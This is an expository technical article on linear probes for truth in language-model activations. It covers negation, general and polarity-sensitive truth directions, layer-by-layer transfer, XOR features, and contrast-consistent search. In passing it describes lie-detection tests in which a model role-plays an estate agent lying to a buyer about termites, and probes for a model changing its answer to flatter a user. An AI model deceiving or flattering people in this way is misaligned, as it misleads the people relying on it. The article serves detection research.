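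*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post by Marks, describes a more general risk that arises when some feature stays constant in the training data. Suppose every training statement comes from the same speaker, Alice. A model might represent truth along one direction and, along another, whether a statement is either true and from Alice or false and from Bob. These two features are indistinguishable in the training data. A probe that weights them equally will fall to chance on Bob's statements, for the same reason as when $\alpha = \beta$.

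Marks tested this on layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B by adding "Alice:" or "Bob:" to the statements about cities. A probe trained on Alice's statements worked well on Bob's, but a probe trained on affirmative statements did worse on negated ones. The difference makes sense because a model has little use for a feature that combines truth with the speaker's name, so that feature is probably weak. The feature that combines truth with polarity is association, which a model needs to predict text.

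### How transfer changes from layer to layer

The plots of LLaMA-2-13B show only a few layers. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) used the same kind of statements about cities and trained a separate linear probe at every layer of four models. They give the most detail for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers.

They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation in the wrong order. Unlike accuracy, AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for classifying a statement as true.

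From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, so almost every true negated statement scored lower than almost every false one. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the early-layer probes may detect surface features instead of truth.

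This fits the evidence from negated prompts, where the base version of the model moves the combined information to the last token only around layer 14.

A researcher who chose layer 8 and tested the probe only on affirmative statements would see nearly perfect results, even on cities that weren't in the training data, and wouldn't discover that the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true.

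### Do the probes read how likely a sentence is?

A language model's main task is to predict text, so its activations should contain information about how likely a sentence is. True sentences are often more likely than false ones. For LLaMA-2-70B, Marks and Tegmark found that truth and the logarithm of a sentence's probability had a correlation of 0.85 for affirmative statements about cities and 0.95 for affirmative statements about Spanish translations. A probe that detected only likelihood would therefore seem to detect truth very well in both sets.

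Negation reverses this relation between likelihood and truth. After "The city of Paris is not in", LLaMA-2-70B assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country. The correlation was −0.63 for the negated cities and −0.89 for the negated translations. A probe for likelihood should therefore do worse than chance on negated statements, as Levinstein and Herrmann's classifiers did on scientific facts. We can't tell from their result whether those classifiers detected likelihood or association.

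If a probe trained on affirmative statements also ranks true negated statements above false ones, as in the middle layers of Llama-3.1, it can't be tracking likelihood alone. This assumes that likelihood and truth are negatively correlated among negated statements in that model.

Marks and Tegmark also tested the explanation directly. They collected 10,000 pieces of text with no particular connection to facts, each ending in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, and trained probes to tell the two kinds apart. These probes did well on some datasets where likelier statements tend to be true, including the Spanish translations. But they did poorly on average across all the datasets, and worse than chance on some where likelier statements tend to be false. Probes trained on true and false statements must therefore rely at least partly on something other than likelihood.

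Azaria and Mitchell made a similar point with single examples. OPT-6.7B assigns "Jennifer Aniston is not an actress" about 400 times the probability of "Jennifer Aniston is a female person", but their classifier gave the first a score of 0.08 and the second 0.64. This is weaker evidence, because the probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on how common its words are. A probe's output could be unaffected by word frequency and still depend on whether the last word was expected.

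None of these tests rules out a probe that relies mainly on truth but also gives some weight to likelihood. The model with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can describe such a probe if likelihood replaces association, with no change to the mathematics. The probe would transfer to negated statements but make more mistakes on them than on affirmative ones, especially when the false ending is very familiar.

### Is the probe or the model at fault?

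Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, propose another reason why results differ. They think Levinstein and Herrmann blamed the probes for a weakness of the model. To test this, they trained four types of probe, including Azaria and Mitchell's neural network, on affirmative statements from one topic and tested them on the negations of the same statements, repeating this for six topics and eight models.

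| Models (base and post-trained versions) | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 (base), 6 of 6 (post-trained) |

For the more capable models, the type of probe made almost no difference. The probes found no truth direction in a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights, where their AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. Bao and colleagues conclude that simple probes are good enough when a model represents truth consistently, and that more capable models are more likely to do so.

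Transfer clearly depends on the model, but the table may overstate how well it works. Bao and colleagues count any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, even if the probe ranks statements only slightly better than chance. They also used only one layer per model. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, which Poulis and colleagues describe as part of a transition between the early and later representations. That model's failures on two topics might disappear a few layers later, and so might some of the failures in Llama-2-7B.

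### What the conflict leaves open

The choice of layer explains a lot, but it doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result. They probed layers 52, 56 and 60 of a 60-layer model, well past the point where truth should have become dominant if LLaMA 30B behaves like the models that Marks and Tegmark or Poulis and colleagues studied. Newer models have this problem too. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, two thirds of the way through the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, probes trained on simple statements ranked negated ones in the wrong order (d′ of −1.28 and −1.43).

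Model size doesn't explain the difference either, since LLaMA 30B is more than twice as large as Llama-2-13B, where transfer succeeded on four topics. The choice of token seems unlikely to explain it, because Levinstein and Herrmann found in early tests that the full stop and the word before it gave similar results. Their statements were more varied than "The city of Paris is in France", and perhaps association predicted the labels better in that mixture than it does in a clean set about cities. No experiment has changed the data while keeping LLaMA 30B, the layers and the classifier the same.

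Marks and Tegmark's hypothesis is consistent with both outcomes. A probe trained on affirmative statements will transfer to negated ones if the truth feature is stronger than the association feature, and will reverse its labels if the truth feature is weaker. The hypothesis is therefore hard to test with transfer scores alone, because accuracy on negated statements reflects the balance between the two features. To find out whether both exist, a researcher has to estimate their directions separately.

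## Is there one truth direction or two?

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) estimates the two directions separately. Along the general truth direction, $t_G$, true statements lie further than false ones, whether affirmative or negated. Along the polarity-sensitive truth direction, $t_P$, this order holds for affirmative statements but is reversed for negated ones.

They worked mainly with the post-trained version of LLaMA-3-8B and read its activations at the full stop. Their statements covered six topics, including city locations, chemical element symbols and the meanings of Spanish words, and each topic had an affirmative set and a negated set. They chose layer 12 of 32 because the activations for true and false statements were furthest apart there, relative to the scatter within each group.

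### An equation for the activation

Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for an affirmative statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation $a$ as

$$a = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P .$$

Here $\mu$ is the average activation over all statements in the same set. Affirmative and negated sets have separate averages, so $\mu$ includes the topic, the sentence template and the roughly constant shift that "not" produces, and the other two terms describe only how true statements differ from false ones.

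The equation has the same form as the model of truth and association in the last section, but the strengths are now the lengths of the two vectors, and the vectors don't have to be at right angles. It predicts the following activations.

| Statement | $\tau$ | $p$ | $\tau p$ | $a - \mu$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | +1 | +1 | +1 | $t_G + t_P$ |
| Paris is in Italy. | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-t_G - t_P$ |
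| Paris is not in Italy. | +1 | −1 | −1 | $t_G - t_P$ |
| Paris is not in France. | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-t_G + t_P$ |

To find $t_G$ and $t_P$, the researchers minimise the sum of the squared distances between the predicted activations and the real ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem, so it has an exact solution. If the data contain equal numbers of all four kinds of statement, the solution is very simple. Let $t_A$ be half the difference between the average true and the average false affirmative statement, and let $t_N$ be the same for negated statements. Then

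$$t_G = \frac{t_A + t_N}{2}, \qquad t_P = \frac{t_A - t_N}{2} .$$

On a single topic, the equation therefore always matches the four averages. Whatever $t_A$ and $t_N$ are, some $t_G$ and $t_P$ reproduce them exactly. Evidence for the equation has to come from topics the fit did not include.

Bürger and colleagues fitted the two directions on five topics and used each direction alone to classify statements about a sixth as true or false. Accuracy along $t_G$ was high for both affirmative and negated statements, while accuracy along $t_P$ was high for affirmative statements and close to zero for negated ones. A direction can be wrong this consistently on an unfamiliar topic only if it carries a lot of information about whether the statements are true, so $t_P$ is not an artefact of the fit.

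In this test, the researchers subtracted the test set's average activation from each activation before classifying it, which puts the threshold between true and false in the right place. A probe that has to judge one statement at a time doesn't have that average, so the test avoids a practical difficulty.

### Why probes trained on affirmative statements fail

A probe trained only on affirmative statements uses just the first two rows of the table. In those rows $t_G$ and $t_P$ always appear with the same sign, so the probe can't learn to separate them. If the probe uses the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, its direction is $t_A = t_G + t_P$.

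An affirmative statement projects onto this direction as $\tau\,|t_G + t_P|^2$, which always has the right sign. For a negated statement, the projection is

$$(\tau t_G - \tau t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\left(|t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2\right).$$

The cross terms cancel, so this holds even if the two directions are not at right angles. As with truth and association, the probe transfers to negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, performs at chance if the lengths are equal, and ranks negated statements in the wrong order if $t_P$ is longer.

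Suppose the directions are at right angles, $t_G$ has length 1, and $t_P$ has length 1.2. True affirmative statements then fall at $1 + 1.44 = 2.44$ and false ones at $-2.44$. True negated statements fall at $1 - 1.44 = -0.44$ and false ones at $+0.44$. The probe gets the negated statements backwards, but they lie much closer to the threshold than the affirmative ones.

Real activations scatter around these points. Dividing the projections by the length of $t_A$, about 1.56, puts affirmative statements 1.56 from the threshold on the correct side and negated ones 0.28 from it on the wrong side. If the scatter along $t_A$ is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the probe will classify 94% of affirmative statements and 39% of negated ones correctly. This resembles the partial reversal that Levinstein and Herrmann found for scientific facts, where accuracy was about 82% on affirmative statements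 and 37% to 41% on negated ones. A probe that ignored "not" altogether would correspond to a $t_G$ of length zero, and would classify only 6% of negated statements correctly in this example.

Accuracy depends on the scatter as much as on the lengths. If the scatter's standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 1, accuracy on negated statements would fall from 39% to 8% with both directions unchanged. A nearly complete reversal therefore doesn't prove that $t_P$ is much longer than $t_G$.

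### How many dimensions does truth take up?

The equation allows for two directions, but real activations could contain more. To check, Bürger and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on. They first subtracted the average activation for each set of statements, then averaged the activations for true and false statements separately. These steps remove most of the variation unrelated to truth.

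For affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60% of the remaining variation. With negated statements added, the first two components together explained somewhat more than 60%. The first had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to $t_G$, and the second 0.93 to $t_P$.

These percentages are high for so few points. The true and false averages in each set are mirror images, so six affirmative sets provide only six independent differences. If those differences had equal lengths and pointed in unrelated directions, one component would explain about 17%. Two components would explain the same share of twelve such differences. Different topics therefore share most of their truth-related structure.

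But they don't share all of it, since almost 40% of the variation lies outside the first two components. The researchers removed $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the activations and found that a new probe could still separate true statements about cities from false ones. They conclude that the model also has features that correlate with truth on only one topic. They therefore use equal numbers of statements from every topic, so that a large set, such as the one about cities, doesn't bias $t_G$ towards features specific to that topic.

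They also tried compound statements, such as "It is the case both that Paris is in France and that Rome is in Italy." Adding these did not produce a third large component. A direction fitted on affirmative and negated statements separated true compound statements from false ones better than one fitted on affirmative statements alone. But there seems to be some additional structure. After they removed $t_G$ and $t_P$, a direction fitted on simple statements no longer generalised, but one fitted on data that included statements with "and" still worked on new statements with "and" or "or".

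Whether researchers find two directions also depends on which statements they include. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, studied 45 pairs of true and false affirmative statements in Qwen2.5-1.5B and found that a second dimension did not improve the AUROC, which was 0.938 with one direction and 0.931 with two. This is consistent with the two-direction model, in which $t_G$ and $t_P$ combine into the single direction $t_A$ when every statement is affirmative.

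### A classifier that uses $t_G$

Bürger and colleagues use their results to build a probe called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). They first fit $t_G$ as above and train a logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. Unlike $t_P$, this polarity direction indicates whether a statement contains a negation, not whether it is true. They then project each statement's activation onto $t_G$ and onto the polarity direction. They multiply the projection onto $t_G$ by the square root of the number of tokens, because longer true and false statements lie closer together along $t_G$. Finally, a second logistic regression predicts truth from the two numbers.

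TTPD doesn't use $t_P$ at all. It needs the polarity direction only because affirmative and negated statements have slightly different thresholds along $t_G$.

The final version of *Truth is Universal* reports that TTPD was 94% accurate both on simple factual statements and on lies. The lies come from role-playing scenarios. In one, the model plays an estate agent who must sell a house with termites and tells a buyer that it knows of no problem with insects. The first version of the paper describes 26 such scenarios, each with a counterpart in which the model has no reason to lie. It also compares TTPD with ordinary logistic regression in more detail.

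On topics outside the training data, TTPD and logistic regression were about equally accurate (93.9% and 94.5%), and contrast-consistent search did worse than both. On statements with "and" or "or", TTPD was more accurate than logistic regression (75.1% against 70.2%). The gap was largest on the role-playing replies, where logistic regression got only 79%. That test used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, and logistic regression's accuracy varied a lot with the training sample (a standard deviation of 8 points, compared with 2 for TTPD).

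It is tempting to credit TTPD's advantage to the separation of $t_G$ from $t_P$, but logistic regression had the same affirmative and negated training statements and also had to ignore $t_P$ to classify them. The difference between the averages of all true and all false statements would do so as well. When the four kinds of statement are equally common, this difference is

$$\frac{(t_G + t_P) + (t_G - t_P)}{2} - \frac{(-t_G - t_P) + (-t_G + t_P)}{2} = 2\,t_G .$$

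So Marks and Tegmark's method of subtracting averages finds the same direction as the least-squares fit if the training data are balanced. This probably explains why TTPD's outputs looked much like those of the averaging method to Bao and colleagues, who left TTPD out of their experiments partly for that reason. The advantage over logistic regression may come instead from having fewer weights to adjust. Logistic regression can give weight to features that predict truth only for the training topics, whereas averaging over topics dilutes them.

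The advantage varies between models. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) trained both types of probe on affirmative and negated statements and tested them on 14 other datasets, including compound statements and more varied facts. In Gemma-2-9B, TTPD was steady from layer 21 onwards, while logistic regression's accuracy fluctuated between layers. For Llama-3.1-8B, the paper reports a peak at layer 16 and no such contrast between the probes.

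### What does $t_P$ represent?

The coefficient of $t_P$ is the product $\tau p$, which is $+1$ for true affirmative and false negated statements and $-1$ for the other two kinds. This pattern is an exclusive or (XOR), because the coefficient is $+1$ when exactly one of "the statement is true" and "the statement is negated" holds.

The table of activations suggests a simpler description of $t_P$ than the product of truth and polarity. That product is $+1$ in both rows that mention Paris and France and $-1$ in both rows that mention Paris and Italy, so for these statements it is the same as association. Any two of truth, polarity and association determine the third, so truth is equally the XOR of association and polarity. A model can get association and polarity fairly directly from the words "Paris", "not" and "France", but truth takes extra computation.

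Poulis and colleagues find that $t_P$ is much more prominent than $t_G$ in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and they conclude that truth probes there mainly capture a sentence's polarity. But a probe that detected only polarity would be at chance on affirmative statements, which all have the same polarity, and the early-layer probes are almost perfect on them. These probes must detect something that differs between "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Italy" and that the model has not yet combined with "not", such as the association between the city and the country.

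Comparisons between numbers support the same conclusion. In LLaMA-3-8B, true and false statements like "Fifty-one is smaller than sixty-two" separate along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. Bürger and colleagues suggest that the model treats these statements as neither affirmative nor negated. Association explains the result more directly. "Fifty-one" and "sixty-two" are no more closely associated in a true comparison than in a false one, so there is no difference for $t_P$ to represent.

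### Useful computation or by-product?

Even if truth is the XOR that the model has to build, a probe that reads it from negated statements may not show that the model evaluates them. Rohin Shah suggested that models often represent the XOR of two features that they also represent separately, even with no obvious reason to do so. Sam Marks thought this was very unlikely, but the experiments he ran to refute it supported Shah, as he reports in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*.

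Marks used the statements about cities that begin with "Alice:" or "Bob:". In layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, a linear probe could detect the XOR of whether the speaker was Alice and whether the statement contained "not", meaning that exactly one of the two was true. The model has no obvious use for this information. Other probes detected the XOR of truth and negation, and the XOR of whether a text contained "true" and whether it contained "banana". Accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in every case Marks tried.

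A linear probe can't compute an XOR from two separate directions, as the first section showed, so the model must have combined the features. But it can't do this for every combination. $N$ features have about $2^N$ subsets, each with its own XOR, which is far more than the number of directions available. One commenter proved a version of this limit.

Marks and the commenters on the post discuss two kinds of explanation. In the first, the XORs are a by-product. For example, if the same attention heads carry information about both the speaker and the negation, they may carry slightly less about the speaker when there is a "not". A probe could detect this systematic difference even if no later layer used it. Marks prefers another explanation of the same kind. Some combinations are useful for a model to represent, as when "Michael" and "Jordan" together name a particular person, and a probe might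 add up many such features to approximate an XOR that the model never computed.

The second kind of explanation is that the model computes XORs because they can be useful. An early layer has little information about what later layers will need, so it might compute many combinations in advance, most of which go unused. One commenter pointed out that combinations with "not" are a special case, since an XOR with negation might be what a model needs to take "not" into account. Marks agreed that models might well have learned to compute such combinations all the time.

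The experiments don't settle the question. Marks shuffled the weights of LLaMA-2-13B and concluded that chance alone could not explain the XORs. But another commenter passed artificial data through small networks with random weights and found that XORs became readable if the data contained duplicate features. A third tested a different model, where probes were over 90% accurate on the speaker and on whether a product review was positive, but at most 75% accurate on the XOR of the two. A probe can reach 75% even if the model doesn't represent the XOR.

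The prominence of truth in the model's activations is a better clue to whether the model computes it for some purpose. In Marks's plots, negation was the first principal component, while the XOR of speaker and negation appeared only from about the sixth onwards. In Marks and Tegmark's plots, which use the same layer of the same model, true and false statements of both polarities separated in the same direction within the first two components. LLaMA seems to represent truth much more strongly than an accidental combination like this XOR. This makes it more plausible that computing truth serves a purpose, but it doesn't show what the purpose is.

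### The balance between layers

If a model combines association and "not" to get truth, $t_G$ should grow relative to $t_P$ through the layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation each direction explains in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% and $t_G$ about 10%. At layer 12, they explained about 33% each. By layer 16, $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$, whose share was falling.

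If the directions are at right angles, these percentages are proportional to the squares of their lengths. At layer 7, $t_P$ would then be $\sqrt{3.8} \approx 1.9$ times as long as $t_G$, so a probe trained on affirmative statements should score false negated statements higher than true ones. This agrees with the AUROC near 0 that Poulis and colleagues found in layers 4 to 10. At layer 12 the lengths would be equal, so the probe should perform at chance on negated statements. In Bürger and colleagues' plots of that layer in the closely related LLaMA-3-8B, true and false negated statements do overlap along $t_A$.

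Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property of truth directions. Bürger and colleagues call the structure universal because it also appears in Gemma-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and the base version of LLaMA-3-8B. The two claims are compatible because many models may go through a stage at which both directions are strong, and researchers who choose the layer where true and false statements separate best may often choose one in that stage.

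### The balance between models

The transition doesn't happen at the same relative depth in every model. Vicidomini tested affirmative and negated statements at layer 14 of the 28 layers in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The direction fitted on affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on new affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where $t_G$ had 0.954. The cosine similarity between $t_A$ and $t_N$ was −0.415. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ have the same length, $t_P$ is still about 1.6 times as long as $t_G$ halfway through the network, whereas $t_G$ is already the stronger of the two at that relative depth in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

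Vicidomini also subtracted the activations for false statements from those for matching true ones, pooled the differences from affirmative and negated statements, and searched for the most prominent direction among them without using information about which statements were negated. The result was almost identical to $t_P$ (cosine similarity 0.959) and had little similarity to $t_G$ (0.157). The equation predicts this, because every difference is either $2(t_G + t_P)$ or $2(t_G - t_P)$, so the longer of $t_G$ and $t_P$ dominates. A method that looks for the most prominent contrast between true and false statements can therefore find $t_P$ even when its data include many negated statements. The study examined 14 models, but the polarity test covers only this one.

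Larger and newer models seem to have a relatively longer $t_G$. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on affirmative statements transferred to negated ones on none of six topics in Llama-2-7B, but on all six in the post-trained Llama-3.1-70B. They infer that $t_A$ and $t_G$ become more alike as models become more capable, and give this as another reason to leave out TTPD.

The choice of layer can't fully explain their results. They probed layer 12 of 32 in both Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, yet transfer succeeded on no topics in the first model and four in the second. Llama-2-7B could reach the transition at a later layer. But they found no layer in that model that clearly separated true from false statements, except for Spanish translations, so it may not represent truth consistently across topics.

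However, a probe can pass their test even when $t_P$ is nearly as long as $t_G$. In the two-direction model, an AUROC above 0.5 means roughly that $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, by any amount. If the lengths are 1 and 0.9 and the directions are at right angles, a probe passes even though $t_A$ and $t_N$ are 84 degrees apart. Success on all six topics therefore doesn't show that $t_P$ has disappeared from the 70B model. The dependence on relative length also helps explain the mixed result for Llama-3.1-8B, because when the two directions are about equally long, small differences between topics determine whether the AUROC falls above or below 0.5.

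Base models may behave differently from the post-trained ones that Poulis and colleagues studied. *Represented but misread* reports the reversed order for the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, which implies that $t_P$ still outweighs $t_G$ in those models well past the point where $t_P$ fades in Llama.

### Is $t_G$ more than an average?

Even where $t_G$ classifies both polarities well, the model may not have a single representation of truth. It might have one feature for the truth of affirmative statements and another for the truth of negated ones. The least-squares fit would return a $t_G$ in this case too, because $t_G$ is the average of $t_A$ and $t_N$. The average would also work. If $t_A$ and $t_N$ have the same length $r$ and the angle between them is $\theta$, then

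$$t_G \cdot t_A = t_G \cdot t_N = \frac{r^2\,(1 + \cos\theta)}{2} ,$$

which is positive unless they point in exactly opposite directions. In Qwen2.5-1.5B they are far from aligned, and $t_G$ still sorts negated statements almost perfectly. The cost is that true and false statements are only about half as far apart along $t_G$ as along the direction fitted to their own polarity.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with different kinds of truth. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained on ordinary true and false statements were close to chance (an AUROC of about 0.55) at detecting when the model changed its answer to agree with a user, but a probe trained on all the datasets did well on each one. The paper therefore argues that poor transfer between two datasets doesn't rule out a general direction, just as the failure of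 $t_A$ on negated statements doesn't rule out $t_G$. It proposes that models contain truth directions ranging from some that work almost everywhere to others that work on a single kind of statement.

But they also say their general direction may be only a mixture of more specific ones. When they added directions to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B as it answered factual questions, most of the specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones, by 0.05 on average. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction may have done badly because it also reflected agreement with users, which has little to do with factual questions. Still, a direction that classifies everything well may not be one the model uses.

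Their work also suggests that the cosines in this section are rough guides. The ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well one probe did on the other's data. A version that gives more weight to directions along which the test activations vary more explained 98%. Two probes can look almost unrelated because they differ in thousands of dimensions that hardly vary and so don't affect the classification.

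For negation, the best evidence that $t_G$ is more than an average of $t_A$ and $t_N$ is that true and false comparisons between numbers separate along $t_G$ alone, although these comparisons belong to neither of the two groups used to fit it. As $t_P$ shrinks across the layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, $t_A$ and $t_N$ approach the same vector, so there are no longer two different directions to average. The good transfer from affirmative to negated statements in the middle layers is therefore stronger evidence for a shared direction than the accuracy of $t_G$ at layer 12.

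A truth direction shared by affirmative and negated statements can still change with the prompt. Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then trained new probes. In later layers, the new probes trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. But in most layers, the new directions for both kinds of statement were almost at right angles to those for plain statements, which had no added text. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of the question also changed the directions, but less. Probes trained on plain statements performed much worse on the question format at some layers, for both affirmative and negated statements.

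## What does contrast-consistent search require of a statement and its negation?

The least-squares fit for $t_G$ needs labels, so a researcher has to know which training statements are true. This is a problem if the goal is to learn a model's answers to questions that nobody can answer yet. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) proposed using a logical constraint instead of labels. A statement and its negation can't both be true, so a probe for truth must give them opposite outputs. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to do this without using labels for which of the two is true.

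### Training a probe without labels

CCS starts from a list of yes-no questions. The researcher answers each question both ways, which gives a contrast pair such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the language model on both texts and stores the last token's activation for each, $x^+$ for "Yes" and $x^-$ for "No".

The two activations differ regardless of truth, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average $x^+$ from each $x^+$ and the average $x^-$ from each $x^-$. They also rescale both sets of activations, but consider this less important.

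The probe has the usual linear form, $p(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. If its outputs for a pair are $p^+$ and $p^-$, the pair costs

$$L = (1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the outputs add up to 1. The second is the confidence loss, which is small when at least one output is close to 0. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the sum of the two losses, averaged over all pairs. Burns and colleagues repeat this from ten random starting points and keep the probe with the lowest loss. To answer a new question, they average $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$, and choose "Yes" if the result is above 0.5.

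The loss can't determine which side of the threshold means "true". If a probe's outputs for each pair add up to 1, replacing every output $p$ with $1 - p$ leaves the loss unchanged. Burns and colleagues try both interpretations on the test set and report the higher accuracy, so the reported accuracy of a CCS probe can't fall below 50%. They also suggest a way to identify the "true" side without labels. If two statements fall on opposite sides, a sentence joining them with "and" should be false, and one joining them with "or" should be true.

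### What the loss rewards

A few cases show how the two terms work together.

| Outputs for a pair | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

Each term rules out a trivial solution to the other. A probe can minimize the consistency loss by always outputting 0.5, and the confidence loss by always outputting 0.

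Neither term of the loss rules out a probe that only detects "not". Suppose the pairs are real negations, and a probe outputs 0.99 for every affirmative statement and 0.01 for every negated one. Its loss is 0.0001 per pair. A probe that outputs 0.9 for the true statement in each pair and 0.2 for the false one gets every pair right, but its loss is 500 times as high. Only subtracting the averages protects against the first probe.

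The confidence loss also means the probe's outputs aren't degrees of belief. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of a probe that outputs 0.6 and 0.4. The confidence loss for this pair is 0.16, so training pushes the outputs towards 0.99 and 0.01, however uncertain the language model may be. At best, the probe indicates which statement the model treats as true, not how confident the model is.

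### "Yes" and "No" instead of "not"

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics, common-sense questions and short stories with two possible endings. The table compares the average accuracy of CCS with that of the model's own answers and of a linear probe trained with labels. (The researchers adjusted the threshold for the model's answers so that it chose each option half the time.)

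| Model | Model's own answers (%) | CCS (%) | Probe trained with labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

A sixth model, T0, had trained on nine of the ten datasets, so the researchers left it out of the average.

In 2022 it was surprising that CCS, which uses no labels and has no access to a model's answers, could be 4 points more accurate than those answers. The models it was tested on are now mainly of historical interest. Only GPT-J predicts the next token from the earlier ones, as most current language models do, and CCS did worse on it than on any of the others.

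Part of the interest in CCS came from an experiment in which Burns and colleagues put absurd answers before each question, for example that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while that of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They also found that correct answers before the question had much the same effect as absurd ones, so the unusual prompt may have confused the model without making it imitate falsehoods. The experiment therefore may not show that CCS still finds the truth when a model starts to write falsehoods.

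We can learn little about negation from these results, because the two texts in a pair differed in an appended answer, such as "Yes" or "No" for general questions and "Positive" or "Negative" for reviews. If a question contained "not", both texts contained it. The model never had to reverse the meaning of a sentence, only to register whether the appended answer was the one it predicted from the question. Burns and colleagues describe the direction they find as consistent across negations, but the only negation in these experiments was swapping one answer for its opposite, such as "No" for "Yes".

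### What CCS should find if there are two directions

Suppose that each pair consists of an affirmative statement and its real negation, and that the equation with $t_G$ and $t_P$ from the last section describes the activations. We can then use the equation and the loss to infer which direction CCS should find, though this inference is not an experimental finding.

Let $\tau$ be $+1$ if the affirmative statement in a pair is true and $-1$ if it is false. The negated statement has the opposite truth value and the opposite polarity, so the product of the two is the same for both statements. After the averages have gone, the activations are

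$$x^+ = \tau t_G + \tau t_P, \qquad x^- = -\tau t_G + \tau t_P .$$

The $t_P$ term has the same sign in both, as we would expect if it represents association.

Write $g = w \cdot t_G$ and $h = w \cdot t_P$ for the weight that a linear probe gives to each direction. Before the function $\sigma$ squeezes them, the probe's outputs are

$$z^+ = \tau(g + h) + b, \qquad z^- = \tau(-g + h) + b .$$

Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the two probabilities add up to 1 exactly when $z^+ = -z^-$, which means

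$$\tau h + b = 0 .$$

This has to hold for both $\tau = 1$ and $\tau = -1$, so $h$ and $b$ must both be zero. The probe must ignore $t_P$. This leaves $z^+ = \tau g$ and $z^- = -\tau g$, and the loss approaches zero as $|g|$ becomes large.

The symmetry that CCS requires therefore holds along $t_G$ but not along $t_P$. A confident probe along $t_P$ would output about 0.99 for both statements in some pairs and about 0.01 for both in the others. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, its average loss is about 1.45, much higher than the 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5.

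The direction $t_A = t_G + t_P$, which a probe learns from labelled affirmative statements, doesn't satisfy CCS either. In the last section's example, $t_G$ has length 1, $t_P$ has length 1.2 and they are at right angles. With $w = t_A$, the probe outputs 0.92 for a true affirmative statement and 0.61 for its negation. It outputs 0.08 for a false affirmative statement and 0.39 for its true negation. The average loss is 0.47. Training on CCS pairs would turn this probe away from $t_P$, even without truth labels.

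Unlabelled pairs of statements and negations can therefore separate $t_G$ from $t_P$, which labelled affirmative statements can't. The CCS probe has to be at right angles to $t_P$, so it won't point exactly along $t_G$ unless $t_G$ and $t_P$ are themselves at right angles. In this idealised model, it will still classify both affirmative and negated statements correctly.

### How much the pairs contribute

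The loss function may matter less than the pairs. Subtracting one activation in a pair from the other gives

$$x^+ - x^- = 2\tau t_G ,$$

so $t_P$ cancels whatever its length. Any method that finds the direction along which these differences vary most will then find $t_G$.

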